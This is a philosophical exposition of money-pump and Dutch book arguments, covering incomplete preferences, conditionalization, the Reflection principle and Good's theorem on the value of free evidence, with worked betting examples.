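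A defender can fairly complain that this reply relies on Separability again, because it judges an agent only by what she can still get. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes this complaint and calls Separability simply wrong. It appeals to updatelessness, the idea that an agent should sometimes choose as if she were also deciding for her counterparts in branches of the tree that did not occur. This idea fits the gambler's plan for the urn well, but it fits the academic's case less well because the dean tosses no coin. Her only benefit from being someone who will refuse C is that she could safely decline to pay the $20 earlier, and she already has that benefit. The essay does not explain why a benefit she has already received should matter to her choice now, so someone who accepts Separability has little reason to give it up.

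Other critics object that the pumps assume an agent with no memory. But Separability allows the academic to remember every offer, and requires only that these memories not change her choice unless they are relevant to what she can still get.

On two of the other accounts, the plan changes the academic herself. Adopting it may alter her preferences, so that she prefers A to C by the last offer, or it may leave her unable to deviate. Gustafsson again treats a change of preferences as a concession, and he takes the empirical finding that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely as a sign that they have learned the lesson. On the second account, it seems she could still deviate by saying yes to the dean.

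Gustafsson has a further objection to both accounts. If the academic can change her preferences or bind herself at the start, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, that extra option belongs in the decision tree. The dean could then attach a cost to it, high enough that she would rather pay the $20. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the academic's preferences lead to the loss, so a defender can't answer the objection by saying that making up one's mind is normally free. Rejecting Separability would not help either, since on both accounts the academic does the best she can at each offer by the preferences she has then.

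She might instead care about keeping to her plan, or about not being pumped. Some writers call this a second-order preference, a preference about her other preferences, but Gustafsson counts it as part of her ranking of outcomes. He then asks why she should care about an old plan once the reasons for it have gone. Machina thought the past can matter in this way, as shown by his example of a mother with an indivisible treat. The mother does not mind which of her children, Abigail or Benjamin, gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give the treat to her.

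Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but he explains her preference by appeal to fairness. On his account, Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the mother does not need to care about options that are no longer available. He thereby concedes that what happened earlier can affect the value of what someone gets now. He still has to hold that fairness, but not constancy, is proper to care about for its own sake.

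A defender can also point out that the academic has lost nothing when the dean first asks for $20, so she could refuse because she dislikes being pumped, without taking a sunk cost into account. Gustafsson answers that the academic can already foresee that she won't end up with A, so she should regard A as lost from the start. But she foresees this only because she expects her later self to take B or C, and a resolute chooser says she can prevent that.

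In the remaining, more modest account, Rabinowicz suggested that an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This does not help the academic, who prefers C to A, but it may help someone who has no preference for abandoning their plan.

### The graduate and the two posts

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) compares a career in law with one as a clarinettist. Suppose a graduate has an offer from a law firm but could join an orchestra instead. She prefers neither post to the other, and this would not change if one of them came with $100 less. She therefore has a preferential gap, and her preferences violate Completeness.

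Some critics object that Completeness would require people to have opinions about every possible pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Not having compared two options is therefore not enough for a gap. The graduate does have a gap, since she has compared the two posts and found that neither ranks at least as high as the other.

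Call the law post A, the same post with $100 less A−, and the orchestra post B. In a pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang described in 1997, the graduate starts with A. A trader offers her B for A and, if she accepts, then offers her A− for B. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so her preferences give her no reason to refuse either swap. If she accepts both, she has lost $100 and is back with a post she could have kept.

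However, her preferences don't require her to accept either swap. She could keep A, or take B and stay with it, and lose nothing either way, so the pump shows only that a gap makes a loss possible. The academic's preferences, by contrast, gave her a reason to pay. The trader also takes a risk, because he may end up having merely exchanged one post for the other.

### Remembering what one has turned down

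The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. If the graduate has given up A for B, she may not take A−, because it is worse than A, so she keeps B. She does not prefer A− to B, so by her own preferences she is no worse off for keeping B. To follow the rule, she has to remember which options she has turned down.

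Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. To do so, the rule would have to exclude an option Y, because the agent had earlier turned down something better, X, and leave only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, Z is also worse than X, so everything the agent can now get is worse than X. But an agent that knew the offers in advance and reasoned back from the end would have foreseen this and taken X, so it would never have had to choose between Y and Z.

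The argument does not extend to the academic, because her strict preferences are not transitive. By the time the dean offers her C for A, she has turned down B, which she prefers to C. The rule therefore requires her to keep A. Following it would save her $20, but unlike the graduate, she would have to act against one of her preferences, because she prefers C to A.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests a simpler rule: trade only for something strictly preferred to what one holds. Under this rule, the graduate never swaps the law post for the orchestra post, so the trader never makes his second offer. But if that offer would have been the law post plus $100, two free swaps would have left her $100 better off, and Wentworth's rule stops her from making the first. By Gustafsson's standard this is not exploitation, because she has paid nothing, but she has still followed a dominated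 strategy.

In this case, Thornley has the agent also look ahead and avoid any course that is worse than another available to it. Keeping the plain law post is worse than ending with the same post and an extra $100, so the graduate makes the first swap. She can then take the improved law post or stay with the orchestra, since neither is worse than anything she could have had.

This reasoning also works when she is unsure which offers are coming. If she thinks there is an even chance of the improved offer, she can treat the first swap as a gamble. Suppose she would accept the improved law post half the time if it came. The swap then gives her a one-in-four chance of that post and a three-in-four chance of the orchestra. She compares this gamble with the law post she holds, and neither choice is dominated. If she has no idea that a better offer might come, she may miss it, but because of her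 ignorance rather than her preferences.

### What Petersen proves

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) states Thornley's idea more generally and more exactly. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it when it chooses, and picks any of them that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent uses its history only to choose among plans that are already acceptable, so it never has to choose against a preference.

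Petersen assumes that the agent has precise credences and that its preferences contain no loop of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. Preferences can meet this second condition without being complete or transitive, but the academic's and the coffee drinker's preferences violate it.

The proofs use two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. When there is no uncertainty, agents that meet Petersen's condition are unexploitable even if they treat each choice as their last and do not use the new rule. Chang's pump and the missed $100 both show that being opportunistic is harder.

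Petersen's argument relies on a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A naive chooser that follows this rule is opportunistic when there is no uncertainty, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated chooser that follows the rule is opportunistic even without that restriction. Petersen also proves that the sophisticated chooser needs the part of the rule that refers to earlier points, because without it backward induction can still lead to a dominated plan. The result for resolute choosers needs little proof, because they never depart from a plan that was good at the start.

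One objection to these results is that the rule protects an agent by gradually filling the gaps in its preferences, until it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean it preferred the hay, because either plan was acceptable when it set off. Likewise, a graduate who chooses the orchestra today could still choose the law post if she were offered both again, even if one of them paid $100 less.

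The answer is less complete when the agent meets options it had never considered, because it could not have included them in its original plan. Petersen proves that, in such cases without chance events, the rule fills in none of the gaps in the agent's ranking if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another permanently limits how much the rule can fill in. Some critics are still dissatisfied, because the agent may act as though it had a complete ranking within a single long decision, and they care about what it will do from then on.

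### A pump that turns caution into a loss

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's pump does not force the graduate to make the swaps. His first response is that she should not accept the first one. He starts from the premise that swapping A for B, and then B for A−, is an irrational sequence. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, he argues, one of the two choices must be irrational. By Separability, it cannot be the second, because she has no preference between B and A− at that point, so it must be the first. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what happens later, so the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps B.

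This calls for a kind of caution. If a choice could lead the graduate to a worse version of something she can have now, and could not lead her to anything she prefers to it, she should avoid that choice. Such caution protects her from Chang's pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, however, Gustafsson constructs another pump that uses it against her. The graduate holds the law post, and she knows that the trader will make these offers in order until she accepts one:

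| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 to end the meeting | Law post, less $100 | The trader makes the second offer |
| Pay $200 to end the meeting | Law post, less $200 | The trader makes the third offer |
| Swap for the orchestra post | Orchestra post | The trader makes the fourth offer |
| Swap for the orchestra post and pay $100 | Orchestra post, less $100 | She keeps the law post |

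Suppose that none of these payments is large enough to make her prefer one career to the other. At the last offer, she might then accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third offer, she might end up with the orchestra post less $100, when accepting would have given her that post for free, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the free orchestra post. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the law post less $200 and the orchestra post, and might choose either. So if she refuses to pay $100 at the start, she might end up with the law post less $200, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the law post less $100. Being cautious, she would pay at once, though she could have kept the law post for free by refusing all four offers.

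The pump also assumes that the graduate's gap between the two posts would remain if either became slightly worse, since the trader reduces the value of both. Gustafsson thinks that whatever makes two options hard to compare should keep them hard to compare whichever one loses a little value.

Under Thornley's rule, if the graduate reached the last offer, she could not pay $100 for the orchestra post, because she would already have turned it down for free. She would keep the law post. At the third offer she could choose either post, and neither would cost her anything. At the second she could not pay $200 to leave, because she would already have refused to pay $100 to leave. Refusing the first offer therefore gets her one of the two posts for free. The caution that previously led her to pay now leads her to refuse, because paying gets her the law post less $100, which is worse than the law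 post for free and no better than the orchestra post for free.

Gustafsson acknowledges that the pump would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans whenever they did not prefer to abandon them, but he denies that it does. Suppose the graduate planned to keep the law post but pays for the orchestra post at the last offer. Her only reason for rejecting that result earlier was that she could have had the orchestra post for free. She no longer can, and she does not prefer the law post, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in the payment. He thinks that if she regrets anything, it should be her earlier refusal.

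But the graduate may follow Thornley's rule without being required to. She has to choose somehow, and relying on her past refusals is at least as good as flipping a coin. If she is certain that she will follow the rule, she has nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson replies that his argument for caution makes no assumption about what she expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain. This is hard to accept, because it means that she must pay $100 to avoid later choices in which she knows she would lose nothing.

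That conclusion relies on the premise that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. Rabinowicz has offered a counterexample. Suppose the graduate is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the orchestra post above both versions of the law post and one that puts it below both. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, but neither supports making both swaps. Each swap is therefore reasonable on one of the rankings, and the fault lies in combining them.

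Gustafsson objects that the agent should have seen the second offer coming, and Rabinowicz suggests adding that she wrongly felt sure she would keep B. Gustafsson's main reply is that a fault of this kind could never guide her, because there is no single moment at which avoiding it would require her to act differently. Thornley's rule does guide her at the second swap, without requiring her to act against a preference. Gustafsson therefore needs to exclude this use of the past to show that her gap is irrational. His case for excluding it is weaker than his case against paying for what one could have kept.

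The dispute also affects Transitivity. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. She violates Transitivity without having a cycle, and the dean's three offers would not force her to pay, because she need not trade X for Z at the end. Gustafsson accepted in 2016 that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rational preferences may have gaps. He thought it would still work if they may be indeterminate but may not have gaps, meaning that the agent must have a complete ranking but it may be unsettled which one. If Thornley and Petersen are right about gaps, this person can keep her preferences and lose nothing. The academic, with her cyclic preferences, can still be exploited unless she is willing to turn down C while preferring it.

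## The case that a guaranteed loss shows a fault in belief

The academic loses her $20 over a sequence of offers, so a defender of her preferences can blame her planning. Planning is harder to blame for a Dutch book. A bookmaker can take 20 cents from the person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain by selling her both bets at once, so she has no later choice where better planning could prevent the loss. The usual conclusion is that her credences are at fault.

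### The theorem and its converse

The laws of probability require that no credence is below 0 and that a proposition that must be true has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. It must either rain or not rain, and it cannot do both, so a person's credences in rain and no rain must add up to 1. Philosophers call credences that break these laws incoherent.

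In the betting argument, someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition is supposed to regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and to be equally willing to buy or sell at that price. If her credences in rain and no rain were both 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would have to pay out $1, losing 20 cents. Now suppose she has credence 0.3 that one horse will win a race, 0.3 that a second horse will, and only 0.5 that one of the two will. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on each horse, for 60 cents in all, and buys from her a ticket on "one of the two" for 50 cents. Whatever her tickets pay, she owes him the same amount, so she loses 10 cents.

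The Dutch book theorem states that if a set of betting prices breaks the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. This alone gives nobody a reason to obey the laws, because a bookmaker might also be able to guarantee a loss to people who obey them. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, rules this out for any finite set of bets. Each bet has an expected value of zero at a person's own prices. If her credences obey the laws, the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values, which is also zero. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists.

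Alan Hájek has pointed out a difficulty that remains even with both theorems. If the bookmaker bought the two tickets on the weather at 60 cents each, the seller would take in $1.20, pay out $1 and be certain to gain 20 cents. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the laws, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek's remedy is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would then buy both tickets at 40 cents each and gain 20 cents for certain. Everyone can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent people are exposed to sure losses.

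### Lewis's argument for conditionalization

A person whose beliefs obey the laws of probability at every moment can still accept bets that guarantee a loss, because of how she plans to revise those beliefs. David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. David Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) illustrates it with a dinner at a restaurant that someone else has chosen.

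Let E be the proposition that the restaurant is Thai, and H the proposition that the diner will enjoy her meal. Her credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in H conditional on E is 0.6. She will soon learn whether E is true. Conditionalization requires her to have credence 0.6 in H if she learns E, but she plans to have credence 0.4.

A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her a conditional bet for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the restaurant is Thai and she enjoys her meal, and he refunds the 60 cents if the restaurant is not Thai. The price is fair by her credences because the bet is equivalent to two ordinary tickets, each worth 30 cents to her. One pays $1 if the restaurant is Thai and she enjoys her meal (0.5 × 0.6 × $1), and the other pays 60 cents if the restaurant is not Thai (0.5 × 60 cents).

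He also sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if E is true. If she later learns E, he buys a ticket from her for 40 cents that pays $1 if H is true. By then her credence in H is 0.4, so she thinks this is fair too.

| Her gain or loss | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, bought for 60 cents | 0 | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Bet on E, bought for 10 cents | −10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents |
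| Bet on H, sold for 40 cents after learning E | no bet | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents | −10 cents |

If the restaurant is Thai, she has bought a bet for 60 cents and sold it back for 40, losing 20 cents. The small bet on E spreads this loss so that she loses whether or not the restaurant is Thai. In general, the guaranteed loss on a $1 bet is the gap between her conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence in E. If she planned a credence above 0.6, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of each bet.

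The patient with the sealed envelope would face the same kind of guaranteed loss, about 17 cents, if she planned to keep her credence at 0.6 after a negative result, when conditionalization requires about 0.16. Skyrms proved a converse here as well, showing that in this kind of set-up no bookmaker can guarantee a loss to someone who has coherent credences and conditionalizes.

Bas van Fraassen observed that the bookmaker has to know at the start how the diner will respond to E. If she had no plan and simply ended up at 0.4, he would not have known which bets to offer. Lewis's argument therefore counts against planning to depart from conditionalization, but not against departing from it without having planned to.

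The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow has shown that otherwise even people who conditionalize may lose. Suppose someone will learn one of two propositions that could both be true. Whichever she learns, her credence that both are true will go up, and a bookmaker who foresees the rise can profit from it.

Lewis also assumed that the diner would never become certain of something false, but Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* shows how to do without this assumption. The bookmaker offers the third bet whatever she comes to believe, and agrees to cancel it if E is false. If she has become certain of E, she considers 40 cents a fair price. If she has become certain that E is false, she expects the bookmaker to cancel the bet, so she doesn't object to it. She loses 10 cents in either case, even if her evidence has misled her.

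### What is wrong with a sure loss

The risk of losing money does not seem to explain why incoherence is irrational. The person with the two bets on the weather can refuse to bet, and may never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit her. Avoiding a sure loss can also conflict with believing what is reasonable. Suppose someone knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable by logic alone, but has no idea which. A credence of about a half seems sensible. But if she has to trade at a matching price, a bookmaker who knows the answer is certain to profit. She could avoid a sure loss only by quoting a price of zero or the full dollar, which would misrepresent what she believes.

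Most defenders therefore follow Ramsey in treating the loss as a symptom. He wrote that a person with incoherent credences would choose differently depending on how her options were described. The two tickets on the weather together guarantee a dollar, but she values them at $1.20 as two tickets and at $1 as a certain dollar. Skyrms developed the idea by treating the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating bets consistently under different descriptions. On this reading, the bookmaker only exposes a fault that is already there. Gustafsson similarly says that a money pump the academic will never meet can reveal a fault in her current preferences.

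Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom, but he thinks Ramsey and Skyrms misidentify the fault. They describe an inconsistency in how a person values bets, and so in her preferences. It would be an inconsistency in her beliefs only if having a credence consisted partly in having certain betting preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti did define degrees of belief through preferences, but Christensen rejects the definition. In his view, the Dutch book argument is of interest only if someone can be more confident of P than of "P or Q", so that one belief fails to produce another that ought to go with it. If that can happen, a belief can also fail to produce the preference it ought to. He adds that a creature with beliefs but no preferences would still be making a mistake if it thought P more likely than "P or Q".

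Christensen proposes instead that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair. Someone with credence 2/3 in P ought, other things being equal, to regard a bet at two to one as fair, even if she dislikes gambling and would never take it. If logic alone shows that a set of bets sanctioned by her credences must lose overall, the bets can't all be fair, and something must be wrong with the credences. Christensen presents this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

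He treats conditionalization in the same way, so he does not need the delay in Lewis's argument. Suppose the diner considers 0.4 the reasonable credence to have in H if she learns E. This judgement sanctions selling a conditional bet on H, given E, for 40 cents today, but her present credences sanction buying the same bet for 60 cents. The bookmaker could make all three bets with her before dinner, and the conflict would be between two attitudes she has at the same time. If she only expects to end up at 0.4, perhaps because she is easily swayed, she has not made that judgement and the argument does not apply to her.

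The first of two serious objections to inferring a fault in belief from the bets is that bets which are fair individually may not be fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would take either of two $2 bets, but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. In 2004 Christensen replied by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. But according to the encyclopedia entry, the argument then shows a fault only in a simple agent's credences combined with such preferences, so it does not show that the same credences are defective in everyone.

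Brian Hedden raised the other objection, which concerns the step from credence to price. Suppose the person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain considers paying 60 cents for the ticket on rain. She would gain 40 cents if it rained and lose 60 cents if it did not. Weighting each outcome by her credence gives 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60, an expected loss of 12 cents. By this calculation a fair price is 50 cents, and if she pays that for each ticket she loses nothing. The price of 60 cents comes from weighting only what the ticket pays out. The two methods agree only for someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, so the argument seems to assume part of what it is meant to prove. A follower of Ramsey could reply that this is the fault Ramsey described, because her valuation of a single purchase depends on how she sets out the sum. But that reply relies on the inconsistency in her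 valuations rather than on the guaranteed loss.

### Pettigrew on judging attitudes by their fruits

Richard Pettigrew raised a more general objection in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019). His example is Joachim, who has credence 0.3 that Sarah is an astrophysicist and credence 0.6 that she is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist. He will pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and he will accept £40 for selling a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. With both bets, he loses £10 if she is both or if she is not an astrophysicist, and £110 if she is an astrophysicist but not a climate activist.

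The argument attributes this result to Joachim's credences, so it needs an account of how the credences lead to the bets. Pettigrew considers several possible connections and rejects them all. The claim that anyone with those credences must make the bets is false, for the reasons Christensen gave. If such a person only very probably will make them, his credences may seldom do much harm. Pettigrew imagines someone with credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. If each credence has a 99 per cent chance of producing the matching bet, independently of the others, he will make all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 times. The fault might also lie in the connection itself. If falling in love made someone eat mud for a week, the irrational thing would be eating the mud, not falling in love.

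Pettigrew thinks the argument defeats itself if it assumes that Joachim's credences rationally require him, or at least permit him, to make the losing bets. If the argument succeeds, his credences are irrational, and he ought to correct them before he bets. But then rationality neither requires nor permits the bets, contrary to the assumption.

The weaker claim that each credence gives Joachim some reason to make the matching bet does not show that his credences are faulty, because good beliefs can also give reasons for acts that together lose money. Someone may believe that a car is two years old, which is some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and also that it has done 200,000 miles, which is some reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief separately would lose him £4,500, though neither belief is faulty.

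Pettigrew extends the objection to money pumps, since preferences, too, are linked to hopes, fears and intentions as well as payments. But the charge of self-defeat is less damaging than it seems, because a defender can restate the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose Joachim's credences are fully rational. Then he may bet according to them. But they justify a combination of bets that must lose, so they are not fully rational after all. The false supposition doesn't weaken the proof. The defender still needs the premise that rational credences can't justify a combination of bets that must lose, which is close to what Ramsey and Christensen were defending. Pettigrew did not abandon such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2020 he proposed treating a person as irrational in belief if she is open to a loss in every situation that is possible as far as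 she can tell.

### Trusting one's later credences

In 1984 van Fraassen used bets like Lewis's to defend a principle about how a person should regard her own future beliefs. Credal Reflection, which he simply called Reflection, requires that

P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r.

It follows that her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The patient's credences fit the principle if she plans to conditionalize. There is a 62 per cent chance of a positive test, which would raise her credence in a bacterial infection to about 0.87, and a 38 per cent chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 0.16. The weighted average is 0.6, her present credence. Credal Reflection differs from Negative Reflection, which concerns how a person ranks options rather than what her credences should be.

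For the betting argument, let E now be the proposition that the diner's credence in H will be 0.4 tomorrow. She thinks E is 50 per cent likely, and her credence in H conditional on E is 0.6, but Credal Reflection requires it to be 0.4. The bookmaker can offer the same three bets as before, and she again loses 10 cents in every case. He doesn't need to know how she plans to revise her credences, because if E is true, her credence in H will be 0.4 and she will think 40 cents a fair price.

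But violating the principle can be sensible. Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone is certain that she will take LSQ, Credal Reflection requires her to have credence 0.99 now that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti, which she has for dinner one day in ten. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten this meal, so her credence that she ate spaghetti today will be 0.1. It would be absurd for her to adopt that credence while looking at her plate.

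Since the bets against these people work in the same way as Lewis's, the counterexamples threaten his argument too. In 1991 Christensen responded by rejecting all betting arguments that combine a person's credences at different times. He compared the earlier and later self to two people who disagree. If one person has credence 0.6 in rain and another has 0.4, a bookmaker can sell a ticket to the first for 60 cents and buy one from the second for 40 cents. Together they are certain to lose 20 cents, but this doesn't show that either is irrational.

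Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that a person's successive selves should fit together better than two strangers do, because otherwise she could not reason or make plans over time. Briggs still wants to keep Lewis's argument and reject van Fraassen's, by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, since her beliefs cannot all be true. Someone who believes that she holds both beliefs only doubts herself. She must be mistaken about something, but what she believes about herself could be true, and she may have good evidence for it. On this account, someone who violates Credal Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, which is different from failing to do so.

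The two faults also produce different kinds of Dutch book. To tell them apart, Briggs holds fixed the bets that a person's actual credences support, and asks whether those bets would lose in every possible situation. Tickets on rain and no rain at 60 cents each would always lose. If the diner's credence in H does not turn out to be 0.4, the bookmaker makes only the first two bets with her, and she loses 10 cents. But if her credence had been 0.4 and she had enjoyed her meal, the same two bets would have won her 50 cents. Because the bets win in that possible situation, they reveal only self-doubt.

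The test gives a different answer for Lewis's argument only because Briggs also assumes that the diner cannot be mistaken about her evidence, and counts only situations in which what she has learned is true. Without this restriction, there would be a possible gain when the restaurant is not Thai, because the diner has again made just the first two bets, and these would have won her 50 cents if it had been Thai and she had enjoyed her meal. One can defend holding her evidence fixed while allowing her later credence to vary, but the contrast between the two arguments depends on that choice.

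Anna Mahtani thinks Briggs's test counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* she proposes that people are incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims being bet on. The argument for the laws of probability passes this test and van Fraassen's fails it, but Mahtani leaves open whether Lewis's passes. Rescorla objects that people bet on particular propositions, so it doesn't matter what would happen if the same words meant something else.

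### When to defer to a later self

Briggs keeps a restricted version of Credal Reflection, called Qualified Reflection. It requires a person to obey Credal Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she learns will be true. This requirement follows from the laws of probability, given that she knows her present credences and that her possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. For example, if her later credence in H will be 0.4, she will have learned something true on which her present conditional credence in H is 0.4. Her present credence in H is 0.4 conditional on each piece of evidence that could bring her to 0.4, so it is also 0.4 conditional on one of them being true.

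The drug and spaghetti cases are not counterexamples to the restricted principle, because neither person is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. But the principle still has consequences that some people will resist. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if she expects to respond correctly to true evidence, she must lower her credence now by as much as she expects to lower it later.

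Hardly anyone can be certain that they will conditionalize, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who expect to make mistakes. Distorted Reflection requires a person's credence in H, given that her later credence will be r, to equal r minus the amount by which she expects r to be too high. Suppose a magician will report the result of a fair coin toss and will convince you completely. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows the result, and you think he will otherwise guess. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. Your credence in heads will then be 1, which is 0.05 too high, so your credence in heads now, given that it will later be 1, should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the flying example, the correction is so large that the later belief makes no difference to what one should believe now.

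### Whether violators face a sure loss

Briggs accepts that there is a Dutch book against those who violate Credal Reflection, but Rescorla argues that there isn't. To make the third bet, the bookmaker has to find out whether the diner's later credence is 0.4. If it is 0.4 but he thinks it isn't, he won't offer the bet, and the diner will be 50 cents better off if she enjoys her meal. Against the reply that she knows her own credence and that the bookmaker may fairly know as much as she does, Rescorla denies that people always know their own credences. A defence lawyer who is fairly sure that his client is guilty may persuade himself that he is unsure.

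This matters when someone who violates Credal Reflection conditionalizes. Suppose the diner and the bookmaker both become certain that her credence in H is now 0.4. Her earlier credence in H, conditional on that proposition, was 0.6, so if she conditionalizes, her credence in H becomes 0.6. She is then wrong about her own credence, but she refuses when the bookmaker offers her 40 cents for a ticket on H. Rescorla proves that someone who has coherent credences and conditionalizes never faces a sure loss in such cases, whether or not she obeys Credal Reflection. Someone who plans to revise her credences differently does face one, even if both sides may be mistaken about the evidence.

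Rescorla's diner escapes because she acts on a credence she is certain she does not have. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine how long someone could stay in such a state. In their example, someone has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. She will become certain of heads if it does, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Credal Reflection. If she remembered this after the toss and knew that her credence was 0.5, she could infer that the coin had landed tails. To remain at 0.5, she must either not know her own credence or have lost her earlier certainty that she would notice heads.

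Zollman and Dorst find that in all three betting arrangements they consider, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss to the person who has lost her earlier certainty. The person who doesn't know her own credence can sometimes avoid a sure loss. If everyone knows that she reliably acts on her credences, then everyone, including her, can learn what she believes from the price she sets for a bet. In two of the arrangements she therefore either corrects herself or faces a sure loss. She escapes in the third, where the bookmaker must fix all his offers in advance. They conclude that a violation can last only if the person doesn't know her own credences and is not fully reliable in acting on them. It is then unclear what a Dutch book against her would show, because all Dutch book arguments assume that credences guide bets.

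Rescorla's proof does not cover the person who takes LSQ, because she will not conditionalize. A bookmaker could buy from her today, for a cent or so, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, then sell it back to her for 99 cents after the drug takes effect. Her response to the drug exposes her to this loss, and she would gain nothing by starting to believe today that she can fly. She would do better to leave her money with a friend. Similarly, a person who expects to misread evidence may have reason not to look at it.

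## Why free evidence should help, and when it may not

Someone who trusts herself to read evidence correctly seems to have no such reason. If free evidence doesn't help, she can ignore it. Good's theorem is stronger, because it means she doesn't have to work out in advance which evidence to ignore. If she looks and then does whatever seems best, she can expect to do at least as well as if she had chosen without looking.

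### The grower and the forecast

A grower has to choose between barley, which is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, and melons, which are worth 10 if the summer is hot and nothing otherwise. Before planting, she can read a free forecast. Let H be the proposition that the summer will be hot, and E the proposition that the forecast is for a hot summer. Her credence in E is 0.5. Her credence in H is 0.9 given E and 0.1 given not-E, which makes it 0.5 overall.

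If she doesn't read the forecast, melons have an expected utility of 5, so she plants barley and gets 8. If she reads it and it is for a hot summer, melons have an expected utility of 9 and she plants them. If it is for a cool summer, melons have an expected utility of only 1 and she plants barley. Reading the forecast is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.5. She has four possible plans:

| After a hot forecast | After a cool forecast | Expected utility |
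|---|---|---|
| Barley | Barley | 8 |
| Melons | Melons | 5 |
| Melons | Barley | 8.5 |
| Barley | Melons | 4.5 |

She can carry out only the first two without the forecast. The forecast has a 5 per cent chance of leading her to plant melons in a cool summer, which would leave her 8 worse off, and a 45 per cent chance of leaving her 2 better off, so she gains 0.5 on average.

The general proof is short. Let EU(X | Eₖ) be the expected utility of option X by the credences she will have after learning the answer Eₖ. The expected utility of X now is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each answer. Let A be the option that is best now. Whatever she learns, she can still choose A, so the option she does choose will be at least as good as A given that answer. Averaging over the answers gives

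Σ P(Eₖ) × max EU(X | Eₖ) ≥ max Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(X | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of looking, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if some option is best whatever she learns. For example, if the forecast could move the grower's credence in H only to 0.7 or 0.3, she would plant barley in either case, and reading it would be worth exactly 8, the same as choosing now. For the patient with the sealed envelope, opening it was worth about 8.1 by her own credences, and shredding it left her with 6.

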